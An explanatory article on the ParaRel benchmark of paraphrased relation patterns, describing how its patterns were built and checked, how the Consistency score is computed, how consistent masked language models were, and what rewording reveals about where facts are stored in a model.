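# ParaRel: using paraphrased relation patterns to test where language models recall facts

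## What is ParaRel, and why would rewording a question reveal where a fact is recalled?

ParaRel (from "paraphrase relations") is a collection of English sentence patterns for testing what facts language models recall. Each pattern expresses one kind of fact, such as which network first broadcast a television series. The collection has 328 patterns covering 38 kinds of fact, each worded in several ways. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* to check whether a model gives the same answer when only the wording of a question changes. In one of their examples, a model should complete "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on" with the same network. A model that completes one with Showtime and the other with ABC is inconsistent, but a model that gives ABC both times is consistent even though it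 is wrong.

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models soon also used the patterns to look for the parts of a model that produce the answer "Showtime". Asking one question in several wordings offers a way to distinguish the parts that carry the fact from the parts that react to the wording.

### Facts, relations and prompts

In this literature, a fact has a subject, a relation and an object, as in (*Homeland*, originally aired on, Showtime). Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, stores its facts in this form. Researchers call a relation N-1 if each subject has only one object but many subjects can share it, as with place of birth. "Shares a border with" is an N-M relation because a subject can have several correct objects. For Greece, Albania and Bulgaria are both correct. Elazar and colleagues measure consistency only on N-1 relations, since two different answers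 to an N-M question need not conflict.

ParaRel takes its facts from *T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018), which used software to match Wikidata facts with sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. The dataset contains 11 million matches across 3.09 million abstracts. The matches can be loose. A sample entry on the *T-REx* website links the fact that Andorra's official language is Catalan to the opening sentence of the article on Andorra. That sentence doesn't state the fact, since it uses the word "Catalan" only to introduce the Catalan versions of the country's name. Such mismatches matter less for ParaRel than for work that relies on the matched sentences, because people chose and checked ParaRel's patterns.

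Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built LAMA, a test of the facts language models know, partly from the T-REx database in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* They chose 41 relations from T-REx, took at most 1,000 facts for each, and wrote one pattern per relation by hand. In ParaRel's notation, a pattern looks like "[X] was born in [Y]", with [X] for the subject and [Y] for the object. Filling in the subject and leaving the object blank gives a prompt, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model then assigns a probability to every candidate word for the blank. Petroni and colleagues say a model knows a fact if it predicts the correct object. They kept only objects that form a single token (a word or piece of a word that the model treats as one unit), so that the model can fill the blank with one prediction. BERT-large, the best model they compared, ranked the correct object first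 for 32.3% of the T-REx facts, averaged over relations.

### What a single wording leaves open

This definition ties knowledge of a fact to one sentence. For some relations, Petroni and colleagues found patterns that worked better than their own and others that worked worse, so they described their scores as a lower bound on what models know. They defended using one pattern per relation by comparing it to a database, which has one identifier per relation and returns nothing to a user who types a different one. The comparison is a fair defence of the scoring, but it gives up much of the appeal of querying a language model, which is that people can ask in their own words.

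A wrong answer, then, may result from the wording of the prompt. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. For the prompt "DirectX is developed by", BERT ranked Intel first, with a probability of about 35%, and the correct answer, Microsoft, second, with about 11%. For "DirectX is created by", it ranked Microsoft first. By combining the predictions from many prompts, Jiang and colleagues raised BERT-base's accuracy on the T-REx part of LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6% without changing the model.

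A right answer can be just as misleading. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) blanked out the subject as well as the object, so that BERT-large had to complete sentences like "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the answers it favoured without a subject correlated at above 0.6 with those it gave when the subject was present, so much of its preference came from the pattern alone. For the relation "work location", the pattern "[X] used to work in [Y]" scored 11%, while "[X] was born in [Y]", which expresses a different relation, scored 40% because its typical completions happened to fit the cities that were common in the test.

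Cao and colleagues conclude that such prompts cannot make masked models into reliable knowledge bases. Their results support a somewhat milder conclusion. Precision fell sharply, from 30.4% to 16.5%, when they built a new test in which every object of a relation occurs equally often. But the most common object in that test covers under 2% of the items on average, so a model that ignored the subject could not have reached 16.5%. The subject therefore does affect the predictions, but we can't tell from one pattern for which facts.

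Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, set out what might lie behind a correct completion. The model may have memorised the sentence by rote, so that a small change of wording defeats it. It may have linked the subject with the object while ignoring the relation, and would then offer Hawaii for almost any sentence about Barack Obama. Or it may have stored the fact in a form that many wordings can reach. To tell these apart, they trained RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, on 100,000 sentences of the form "S was born in O" and 100,000 of the form "S died in O", until it completed 98% of them correctly. The sentences about deaths gave each person a second place, so that a bare link between person and place would not be enough. Then they changed the wording:

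| Wording of the query | Correct completions |
|---|---|
| S was born in O (as in training) | 98% |
| The same, with an ellipsis added | 95% |
| S, who is from O | 35% |
| A query in question form | 32% |
| S is from O | 20% |

The test is harsh because the extra training showed the model each fact in only one wording, whereas ordinary text states well-known facts in many ways. The rewording is also inexact, since a person can be "from" a place without having been born there. Still, the experiment shows that a model can complete a sentence almost perfectly yet fail to recall the fact when the sentence is reworded. Recall was better when the model's internal representations of the two wordings were closer.

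Newer and larger models are still sensitive to wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested four open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in English and Spanish, and found that the gap between the two languages narrowed when the scoring allowed for paraphrases of the answers. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) deals with models that answer a question correctly but then fail its paraphrase. It treats such failures as a practical sign that a fact is unstable, because it is hard to determine directly whether a model "truly" knows something.

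### The parts of a transformer

To ask where a model recalls a fact, we need to know roughly how the model is built. BERT, GPT and LLaMA are transformers, which split text into tokens and keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. A stack of blocks revises these vectors in sequence, and the model computes its prediction from the final vectors. Each block has two main modules, attention and a feed-forward network.

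Attention moves information between positions in a text. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) defines an attention layer as computing, for each position, a weighted sum of vectors from the positions in the text, with weights that depend on the content of those positions. Information about *Homeland* can therefore reach the blank at the other end of the sentence.

Masked models such as BERT are trained to predict hidden words within a text, so every position can use the text on both sides. Left-to-right models such as GPT and LLaMA are trained to predict the next token, so no position can use later text. This matters for ParaRel because some of its patterns put the object first. For example, Elazar and colleagues list "[Y]'s series Seinfeld" as a rewording of "Seinfeld was aired on [Y]", and a left-to-right model would have to predict the network before the series is named. LAMA has the same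 problem, and *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) describes the usual workaround, which is to test left-to-right models only on sentences whose blank comes last.

The feed-forward network works on each position separately. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, it consists of two linear transformations with a simple non-linear function between them. Leaving out constant terms, one can write its output for an input vector x as a sum:

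FFN(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ, where aᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Each term of the sum belongs to one neuron. Training fixes the neuron's two vectors, kᵢ and vᵢ. The neuron's activation, aᵢ, depends on how well the input matches kᵢ and determines how much of vᵢ the network adds to the output. BERT-base has 12 blocks with 3,072 such neurons each, or 36,864 in all.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading this sum as a memory, where kᵢ is a key that detects a pattern in the text and vᵢ is the value the network retrieves. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer left-to-right model, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most, and asked graduate students what the fragments had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial; one neuron in the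 first layer, for example, responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, the patterns depended more on meaning, and a neuron in the last layer responded to passages about television shows, whatever their wording.

The interpretation of the layer as a memory is still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents it as one interpretation among others. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates hundreds of neurons in a layer at once, and that in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word differed from that of every individual neuron in it. The memory interpretation should therefore not be taken to mean that each neuron stores one fact.

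### From wording to location

Localisation means finding which parts of a model produce a behaviour, here recalling a fact. A simple way is to give the model the prompt "Homeland originally aired on", measure the probability of "Showtime", then set one neuron's activation to zero and measure again. If the probability drops sharply, the neuron contributed to the answer.

But the neuron contributed to the answer *to that prompt*, and it could have done so in several ways. It may link *Homeland* to Showtime. It may react to the words "aired on" and raise the probability of every television network, or it may only raise the probability of a proper name at the end of a sentence of this shape. Zeroing the neuron lowers the probability of Showtime in all of these cases. A result from Elazar and colleagues gives some support to the worry that the neuron responds to the wording. They clustered the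 models' last-layer vectors at the position of the blank, and the clusters followed the pattern more than the subject. Much of what the model computes where it gives its answer therefore relates to the sentence rather than the fact.

Paraphrases help because they change the wording but keep the fact. If a component carries the fact, it should matter under every wording. If it matters for "originally aired on" but not for "premiered on", it may carry syntax or vocabulary instead. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that prompts for the same fact share the neurons that express it and, if the prompts are diverse enough, do not share other neurons. They therefore used ParaRel to select neurons that score highly across most prompts for a fact, which they call knowledge neurons.

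Both hypotheses can fail. Every prompt about *Homeland* contains the word "Homeland", so a neuron that responds to the name will pass the filter however the prompt is reworded. A neuron like the one for television shows may also pass, even though it would be equally active for *Seinfeld*. Passing the filter shows only that a neuron doesn't depend on the words that changed. To show that the neuron belongs to one particular fact, a researcher must also test it on other facts. The filter can also discard a neuron that helps store the fact. A model may have learned the same fact separately from differently worded texts and hold it in more than one place, in which case a neuron that matters under only one wording would still be part of how the model stores it.

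Rewording a prompt may therefore change a model's answer without changing its use of the component that researchers have located, or the reverse. A model might complete both *Homeland* prompts with Showtime but rely on different neurons each time. It might also change its answer while the neurons behind the correct one keep working as before. The DirectX example is compatible with this second possibility. Intel's probability fell from about 35% to 10%, so a consistency test registers a different answer, even though the probability of the correct answer, Microsoft, stayed at about 11%.

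## How were the patterns written and checked?

Comparing a model's behaviour under two wordings is informative only if the wordings mean the same thing. If their meanings differ, a model that gives two different answers may be right both times, and a neuron that matters for only one prompt may reflect that difference. Conclusions drawn from ParaRel therefore depend on where its patterns came from and how closely their meanings match.

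### How close in meaning the patterns had to be

Few natural rewordings of a sentence are logically equivalent to it, meaning that neither can be true while the other is false. For example, "Seinfeld was aired on" and "Seinfeld originally aired on" are not equivalent, because other channels later showed reruns. Elazar and colleagues settled for quasi-paraphrases, a term from Rahul Bhagat and Eduard Hovy's *What Is a Paraphrase?* (2013) for wordings that convey roughly the same meaning. They compare this looser standard to the way natural language processing treats entailment, where one sentence follows from another if a reader would normally infer it, even if the inference isn't logically guaranteed.

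The looser standard suits a test of consistency. Strict equivalence would have excluded many rewordings that people actually use, and the aim was to test whether models handle those consistently. But the looser standard also allows patterns for the same relation to differ in meaning. For place of birth, ParaRel has "[X] was born in [Y]", "[X] is originally from [Y]" and "[X] is native to [Y]". Someone born in Geneva while her parents were on holiday there might be originally from Lyon. In one example from Elazar and colleagues, BERT-large correctly completes "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but completes "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with Madagascar. A likely reason is that English speakers use "native to" mostly for plants and animals.

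*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) classifies patterns by whether their meaning matches the relation exactly, is narrower, is broader, or overlaps with it only in part. The paper puts one of ParaRel's patterns for religion, "[X] is a follower of [Y]", in the partial-overlap group. The pattern works for a person and a faith, but people also follow philosophers and football clubs, and a religious school would not usually be called a "follower" of its religion.

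### Four sources of patterns

Elazar and colleagues started with LAMA's patterns, one per relation, as the base patterns. They then added paraphrases from LPAQA, a set of prompts that Jiang and colleagues had built automatically. Some LPAQA patterns come from translating a pattern into another language and back. Others come from sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact. These can easily be wrong, since a sentence that mentions a person and a city may not be about the person's work there. For work location, LPAQA includes "[X] arrived in [Y]", which *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* cites as an example of a low-quality pattern. Elazar and colleagues kept only the LPAQA patterns they judged to be correct paraphrases.

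Next, the annotators searched Wikipedia with SPIKE, a search engine that lets users specify a sentence's grammatical structure as well as its words. They looked for sentences containing the subject and object of a T-REx fact and extracted patterns from them by hand. These sentences resemble the ones LPAQA used, but for ParaRel a person decided whether each one stated the relation. Finally, the annotators wrote more paraphrases of the base patterns.

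Every model that Elazar and colleagues tested was trained partly on Wikipedia, which is BERT's main source. A model may therefore have seen a pattern from Wikipedia many times, perhaps in the sentence that states the fact, while a paraphrase that an annotator invented may be rare in any text. If a model does better with the Wikipedia pattern than with the paraphrase, the reason may be that the wording is more familiar.

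Two more experts then went through all the patterns, corrected them, discussed the doubtful ones, and discarded any they could not agree on. Elazar and colleagues say in their conference slides that everyone who collected or verified the patterns also co-wrote the paper, so nobody outside the team had checked the patterns at this stage.

### How many patterns, and for which relations

ParaRel keeps 38 of LAMA's 41 relations. Elazar and colleagues dropped three because they were poorly defined or mixed different kinds of entity, which makes it hard to write a pattern that fits every fact. The genre relation had a milder version of this problem. Most of its facts in T-REx concern music, and LAMA's pattern is "[X] plays [Y] music", so they kept the relation but removed facts with objects such as "satire", "sitcom" and "thriller".

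ParaRel has 328 patterns, an average of 8.63 per relation. The smallest set has two patterns and the largest has 20, so ParaRel tests some relations much more thoroughly than others. On average, a relation's patterns have 4.74 different syntactic structures and 6.03 different choices of words, so many patterns share their grammar or vocabulary with another pattern of the same relation. To compare syntax in their experiments, Elazar and colleagues used a parser, a program that identifies the grammatical links between words. They counted two patterns as having the same syntax if the chain of links from subject to object was the same.

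*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts. It credits Dai and colleagues with writing the patterns, but the average it gives, 8.63 patterns per relation, is the average for ParaRel.

Writing patterns by hand limits their number. *UniArk* (2024) introduced ParaTrex, a machine-written counterpart with 1,526 paraphrases for 40 relations, or about 38 per relation. For each relation, its creators gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo the base pattern and Wikidata's description, then asked for 40 paraphrases, repeating the request until the results were satisfactory. ParaTrex covers far more wordings than ParaRel, but people considered each ParaRel pattern individually.

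ParaRel treats 31 of its relations as N-1, meaning that a subject has a single object, and seven as N-M, including shared borders, diplomatic relations and twin towns. LAMA counts only 25 N-1 relations. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* also labels 25 as N-1. The difference is six relations that it labels N-M and ParaRel treats as N-1: country of citizenship, occupation, languages spoken, developer, work location and field of work.

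At first sight ParaRel's choice looks wrong, because people can have two passports or several occupations. It makes more sense in light of the facts in the dataset. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models*, counted how many facts in each N-1 relation have a subject that occurs more than once:

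| Relation | Facts | Facts with a repeated subject |
|---|---|---|
| Country of citizenship | 958 | 0 |
| Occupation | 821 | 0 |
| Languages spoken | 924 | 2 |
| Developer | 588 | 12 |
| Work location | 853 | 21 |
| Field of work | 571 | 52 |
| Official language | 900 | 280 |

For the six disputed relations, the data nearly always list one object per subject, but other objects may also be correct. If a model calls someone a politician under one pattern and a diplomat under another, both answers may be true even though the dataset contains only one of them. By contrast, nearly a third of the facts for official language (the last row) have a repeated subject, although LAMA and ParaRel both treat the relation as having a single answer. Hagström and colleagues removed it from their revision of ParaRel.

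### Did other people agree that the patterns match?

Elazar and colleagues asked graduate students in natural language processing from outside the team to judge a sample of the patterns. The sample included up to five paraphrases from each relation, each paired with the base pattern. The students saw each pair as two sentences, with the same subject and object from T-REx filled in, and had to decide whether one paraphrased the other. As a control, some pairs combined patterns from different relations. These sentences also shared a subject and object, so the students could recognise a control only from the wording. Each task consisted of five supposed paraphrases and two controls.

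The study covered 156 supposed paraphrases and 61 controls, with one answer for each pair. The students agreed with the authors on 95.5% of the paraphrases (about seven disagreements) and 98.3% of the controls (about one). Elazar and colleagues then looked into the disagreements and fixed many further problems in the collection.

These results are good but easy to overestimate. When a student's answer differed from the authors' label, the student had to judge the pair again, so that random mistakes could be corrected. The request to reconsider also hinted that the first answer was unexpected, and the paper reports no separate score for the first round. Because each pair got only one answer, the study measures how far the students agreed with the authors, but not how far they would have agreed with each other. The controls rule out that the students simply accepted everything, but it is much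 easier to reject a pattern from another relation than to notice that "originally from" doesn't quite mean "born in".

The students compared each paraphrase only with the base pattern, whereas the consistency score uses all pairs of patterns. Their check therefore doesn't establish that the paraphrases match each other in meaning. For example, "is originally from" and "is native to" may each be close enough to "was born in" without being equally close to each other.

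The students also judged only whether two sentences meant the same, not whether they sounded natural. For example, ParaRel's pattern "[X] is [Y] citizen" produces "is France citizen" when the object is a country. A reader can understand this and accept it as a paraphrase, but the broken grammar may affect a language model's predictions.

Elazar and colleagues also checked the patterns with the models they tested, and every pattern led each model to at least one correct answer. They take this as a sign of quality, but it is a very weak test, since one correct answer among hundreds of facts is enough to pass. A baseline that ignores the pattern and always gives the relation's most common object also passes for 97.3% of the patterns.

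### What changes from one pattern to another

Elazar and colleagues took 100 pairs that the students had accepted as paraphrases and sorted the differences into types. Nine of the types come from Bhagat and Hovy. They added the other four, which are irrelevant additions, topicalization (moving a clause to the front), apposition (placing two noun phrases side by side so that one identifies the other) and other syntactic movements.

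| Type of change | Pairs | One pattern | The other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | 41 | [X] died in [Y] | [X] expired at [Y] |
| Function words | 16 | [X] is [Y] citizen | [X], who is a citizen of [Y] |
| Irrelevant addition | 11 | [X] shares border with [Y] | [X] shares a common border with [Y] |
| Converse | 10 | [X] maintains diplomatic relations with [Y] | [Y] maintains diplomatic relations with [X] |
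| Tense | 10 | [X] is developed by [Y] | [X] was developed by [Y] |
| Other syntactic movement | 10 | [X] and [Y] are twin cities | [X] is a twin city of [Y] |
| Topicalization | 8 | [X] plays in [Y] position | playing as a [Y], [X] |
| Active or passive voice | 7 | [X] is owned by [Y] | [Y] owns [X] |
| Verb and noun | 7 | The headquarter of [X] is in [Y] | [X] is headquartered in [Y] |
| Apposition | 4 | [X] is the capital of [Y] | [Y]'s capital, [X] |
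| External knowledge | 3 | [X] is represented by music label [Y] | [X], that is represented by [Y] |
| Noun and adjective | 2 | The official language of [X] is [Y] | The same sentence, but ending in "is the [Y] language" |
| Aspect | 1 | [X] plays in [Y] position | playing as an [X], [Y] |

The numbers add up to 130 because one pair can differ in several ways. In the last row, [X] and [Y] seem to be swapped by mistake.

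Fewer than half of the pairs involve a synonym. Most of the others keep the same main words and differ in grammar, tense or small words. Such pairs are still useful for measuring consistency, since a model that changes its answer when "is developed by" becomes "was developed by" is unreliable. But they are much less informative for localisation, because a neuron that responds to the word "developed" will be active under both wordings.

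### Two relations, pattern by pattern

How well the patterns separate wording from fact also varies between relations. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), which uses ParaRel to build its own test set, lists the patterns that put the subject first and the object last. For place of death there are eight, three with "in" and five with "at":

- With "in": [X] died in [Y]; [X]'s life ended in [Y]; [X] passed away in [Y]
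- With "at": [X] died at [Y]; [X] succumbed at [Y]; [X] expired at [Y]; [X] passed away at [Y]; [X] lost their life at [Y]

The eight patterns use nearly the same grammar with different words. Apart from the subject, they share only "in" or "at". A neuron that matters under all eight is unlikely to depend on one particular verb, although it could still respond to the general idea of dying. This variety also produces some odd English, because the objects are mostly cities and people rarely write that someone "succumbed at Edinburgh". Hagström and colleagues flag four of the five patterns with "at" as unidiomatic.

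The relation "capital of" is almost the reverse. That list has six patterns for it, and Hagström and colleagues give four more that start with the object. Together they form a regular grid:

| Construction | With "capital" | With "capital city" |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | [X] is the capital of [Y] | [X] is the capital city of [Y] |
| Apposition | [X], the capital of [Y] | [X], the capital city of [Y] |
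| Relative clause | [X], that is the capital of [Y] | [X], that is the capital city of [Y] |
| Possessive sentence | [Y]'s capital is [X] | [Y]'s capital city is [X] |
| Possessive apposition | [Y]'s capital, [X] | [Y]'s capital city, [X] |

These ten patterns vary in grammar and word order, but all contain the word "capital". A neuron that responds to that word and raises the probability of country names would affect the prediction under all ten patterns, for every capital in the dataset. Agreement across patterns is therefore weaker evidence with this relation than with place of death, even though this relation has more patterns.

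Some patterns also serve more than one relation. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* lists 16 patterns for country of origin and 14 for location of formation. Eight patterns appear in both lists, including "[X] was created in [Y]" and "[X] originated in [Y]". The expected answer is the city of Berlin for the record label Sonar Kollektiv, but the country of Romania for the television show *Dansez pentru tine*. The phrase "originated in" doesn't indicate whether the answer should be a city or a country. A neuron that responds to this phrase can't be specific to either relation, even if it reliably passes a comparison across the patterns of one of them.

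## How is consistency computed, and how consistent are models?

Elazar and colleagues measure the agreement between a model's answers with a score called Consistency, and they also report several measures of correctness. For all of these measures, the model's answer is the object it ranks highest in a candidate set, which lists the objects that occur with the relation in the data. For place of birth, the set contains cities such as Paris, London and Tokyo. Without a fixed list, a model asked for a TV network may fill the blank with a word like "tv", which fits the sentence but doesn't name a network.

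### From answers to scores

Accuracy is the share of facts for which the model ranks the correct object first when prompted with the relation's base pattern, the one from LAMA. It doesn't count results from the other patterns.

Consistency uses all the patterns but ignores the correct answer. A relation with n patterns has n(n−1)/2 pairs of patterns. For every fact and every pair, the calculation checks whether the model gave the same object both times:

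Consistency = agreeing pairs over all facts ÷ (number of facts × n(n−1)/2)

Suppose a relation has four patterns, and a model completes them for *Seinfeld* with NBC, NBC, ABC and NBC. Four patterns make 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6 pairs. The first, second and fourth answers match one another, which gives three agreeing pairs. The other three pairs all include the third answer, and they disagree. Consistency for this fact is therefore 3/6, or 50%, even though three quarters of the answers are NBC. With four patterns, only five scores are possible:

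| Answers to four patterns | Agreeing pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| Three the same, one different | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Two of one kind, two of another | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Two the same, the others both different | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| All different | 0 of 6 | 0% |

One can read Consistency as the chance that two different patterns, picked at random, produce the same answer. *UniArk* also reports a simpler variant, which compares each paraphrase's answer only with the original prompt's answer. In the *Seinfeld* example, this variant gives two matches out of three if the model answers the original prompt with NBC, but none if it answers with ABC. Comparing all pairs avoids this dependence on which prompt is the original.

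Elazar and colleagues add four measures that bring the correct answer back in:

- Consistent-Acc is the share of facts that the model gets right with every pattern of the relation.
- Succ-Objs is the share of facts that it gets right with at least one pattern.
- Know-Const is Consistency calculated only on the facts that the model gets right at least once.
- Unk-Const is Consistency calculated only on the facts that it never gets right.

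NBC is the correct network for *Seinfeld*, so the fact in the example counts towards Succ-Objs but not towards Consistent-Acc. Its 50% consistency counts towards Know-Const. Whether the fact counts towards Accuracy depends on which of the four patterns is the base pattern. Elazar and colleagues calculate each measure per relation and then average over relations, so a relation with few facts counts as much as one with many.

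### Agreement without knowledge

Elazar and colleagues list BERT-large's answers to three patterns for several subjects, four of which show how agreement and correctness come apart:

| Subject | Correct object | BERT-large's three answers | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wales | Cardiff | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | 3 of 3 |
| Yahoo! Messenger | Yahoo | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | 3 of 3 |
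| Nissan Livina Geniss | Nissan | Nissan, Renault, Renault | 1 of 3 |
| iCloud | Apple | Microsoft, Google, Sony | 0 of 3 |

Yahoo! Messenger gets the same score as Wales, but the model repeats a wrong answer for it, even though the right answer is part of the product's name. For the Nissan car, the only two answers that match are both wrong.

A baseline that always gives the relation's most common object has 100% Consistency by construction, but its Accuracy is 23.1%. Its Consistent-Acc is also 23.1%, because whenever the common object is correct, the baseline is right under every pattern. Researchers who use Consistency to choose facts for localisation may therefore be looking for the source of a default answer. Consistent-Acc is a better filter, but a fact can still pass it without any recall if its object is the most common one in the relation.

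### What the 2021 models scored

Elazar and colleagues tested versions of BERT and two related masked models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They kept only the facts whose object was a single token in every model's vocabulary, and calculated Consistency on the 31 N-1 relations.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common object | 23.1% | 100.0% | 23.1% |
| BERT-base | 45.8% | 58.5% | 27.0% |
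| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 48.7% | 60.9% | 29.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0% | 52.1% | 16.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-base | 29.8% | 49.8% | 16.7% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |

Whole-word masking is a training variant that masks all the pieces of a split word together. BERT-large's Accuracy is well above the 32.3% that Petroni and colleagues reported on LAMA, mainly because the model chooses from a short list instead of its whole vocabulary. Even with the short list, nearly four in ten pairs of BERT-large's answers differ. Both RoBERTa models and ALBERT-base have a lower Consistent-Acc than the baseline that ignores the subject.

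Consistency varies widely between relations. BERT-large reaches 92% Consistency on "capital of" but only 44% on "owned by". Part of this gap may arise because the patterns for "capital of" all contain the word "capital".

Relations with higher Accuracy also tend to have higher Consistency. The correlation ranges from 0.67 for RoBERTa-base to 0.82 for BERT-large. Some correlation is unavoidable, because two correct answers to an N-1 question always agree, while two wrong answers can differ.

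BERT-large is also more consistent on known facts than on unknown ones, scoring 65.2% on Know-Const and 48.1% on Unk-Const. This gap is more telling because the way the facts are split should narrow it. A model that gives many different answers for the same fact has more chances to hit the correct one, so some facts with inconsistent answers end up in the "known" group and lower its Consistency.

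BERT-large gets 65.7% of facts right with at least one pattern, and ALBERT-base gets 45.8%. Elazar and colleagues take the facts they miss with every pattern as evidence that the models don't store a large part of the facts in T-REx. Failure under eight or nine wordings is fair evidence of this, although another wording might have worked. A single success is weaker evidence that a model stores a fact, because a baseline that always guesses the most common object scores 23.2% on the same measure.

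Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT does best because Wikipedia makes up most of its training text, whereas RoBERTa and ALBERT also learned from a lot of other text, which may contradict Wikipedia or crowd it out. They also tested four smaller RoBERTa models that other researchers had trained only on samples of Wikipedia and books. The model trained on the largest sample, one billion tokens, scored 38.0% Accuracy, 50.6% Consistency and 18.0% Consistent-Acc. The standard RoBERTa-base learned from far more text but has nearly the same Accuracy and Consistency, and its Consistent-Acc is slightly lower. This fits the explanation, although nobody varied the share of Wikipedia on its own.

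The smallest of the four models, trained on one million tokens, was more consistent (37.1%) than those trained on ten million (29.8%) and 100 million (31.5%), but its Accuracy was only 11.2%. A model that has learned little may keep predicting the same few objects, which would raise its Consistency without making it more accurate. The smallest model also had far fewer parameters, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the amount of text.

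Elazar and colleagues then asked how much of the inconsistency comes from grammar alone. They compared pairs of patterns that use the same words. BERT-large's Consistency was 67.5% on pairs with a different syntactic link between subject and object, and 78.7% on pairs with the same link, which differ only in details such as tense or word order. The two groups contain different patterns from different relations, so the gap is not a clean measure of the effect of syntax. But even on pairs with the same words and the same link, the model changed its answer in about one in five cases.

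### The vectors at the blank

To look for a cause inside the models, Elazar and colleagues filled the patterns with subjects, left the object blank and recorded the last-layer vector at the blank. They grouped these vectors with k-means, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups by distance, once with as many groups as the relation has patterns and once with as many as it has subjects. They compared the groups with the true labels using V-measure, which is highest when every group contains only one label and every label stays in one group.

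The groups matched the patterns better than the subjects, and comparing them with objects instead of subjects gave similar results. The vectors for "Wales" in two different patterns therefore tend to be further apart than the vectors for "Wales" and another country in the same pattern. In a two-dimensional plot, BERT-large's vectors for the capital relation also grouped mostly by pattern, even though the model is highly consistent on that relation.

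K-means groups vectors by whatever makes them differ most, which need not be what decides the model's answer. A model scores each candidate by comparing the final vector with a vector for that candidate, so two final vectors can lie far apart because one sentence is in the past tense and still both favour Cardiff. The analysis therefore doesn't show that the model computes its answer from the wording, with no part of it representing the fact independently. Elazar and colleagues found evidence that what separates the vectors can differ from what decides the answer when they correlated the V-measure scores with Consistency. The correlation was close to zero for every model except BERT-large with whole-word masking, where it was about 0.4. They conclude that only a subset of the representation explains what the model predicts.

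The distance between whole vectors is therefore a poor guide to whether two prompts use the same stored fact. The analysis also covers only one position in one layer, so it can't show whether the model retrieved the fact in an earlier layer, or at the subject's position, before the result reached the blank.

*Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024) measured the extraction rate of individual modules in instruction-tuned LLaMA models, which is roughly how often a module's output already favours the word that the model finally predicts. Extraction rates in the feed-forward networks of layers 18 to 20 correlated with ParaRel consistency at 0.87 to 0.94. For attention, the correlations were between 0.65 and 0.93 in seven of the layers from 13 to 21. These correlations are high, but their p-values correspond to only about ten data points. A correlation across models also can't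 establish that these layers make the answers consistent, since a better model may have both higher extraction rates and more stable answers.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Ordinary training doesn't directly optimize a model for consistency. It trains the model to predict each missing word, and if texts in two styles contradict each other, the model predicts best by imitating each style. Elazar and colleagues therefore continued training BERT-base with an added penalty for disagreement between paraphrases.

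A penalty on different top answers would be hard to train with, because the top answer changes in jumps, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. They compared the model's probabilities instead. For each pattern n, let Qₙ be the distribution of probability over the candidate set. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution P is from another distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y)), summed over all candidates y

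It is zero if the two distributions are identical. Because D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ, Elazar and colleagues add both, and sum over all pairs of patterns:

L_c = Σ [D(Qₙ‖Qₘ) + D(Qₘ‖Qₙ)], over all pairs n < m

Consistency checks only whether two patterns give the same answer, while this penalty measures how much their probabilities differ. Suppose there are two candidates, NBC and ABC. If one pattern gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and another gives 0.9 and 0.1, both patterns predict NBC, so Consistency counts an agreement, but the penalty is about 0.54. If the second pattern gives 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the answers differ, but the penalty is only about 0.16. Training therefore pushes the model to give each candidate the same probability under every wording, which encourages identical answers only indirectly.

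There is also a trivial way to make the penalty vanish, which is to ignore the subject and produce the same distribution every time. To discourage this, the full loss keeps ordinary masked-word training alongside the penalty:

L = λ · L_c + L_MLM

L_MLM is the usual loss for predicting hidden words, calculated on the filled-in patterns, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Elazar and colleagues trained on only three relations (original language, original network and "named after"), used three others to choose settings, and tested on the remaining 25.

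| Training of BERT-base | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Full method | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Without the consistency penalty | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
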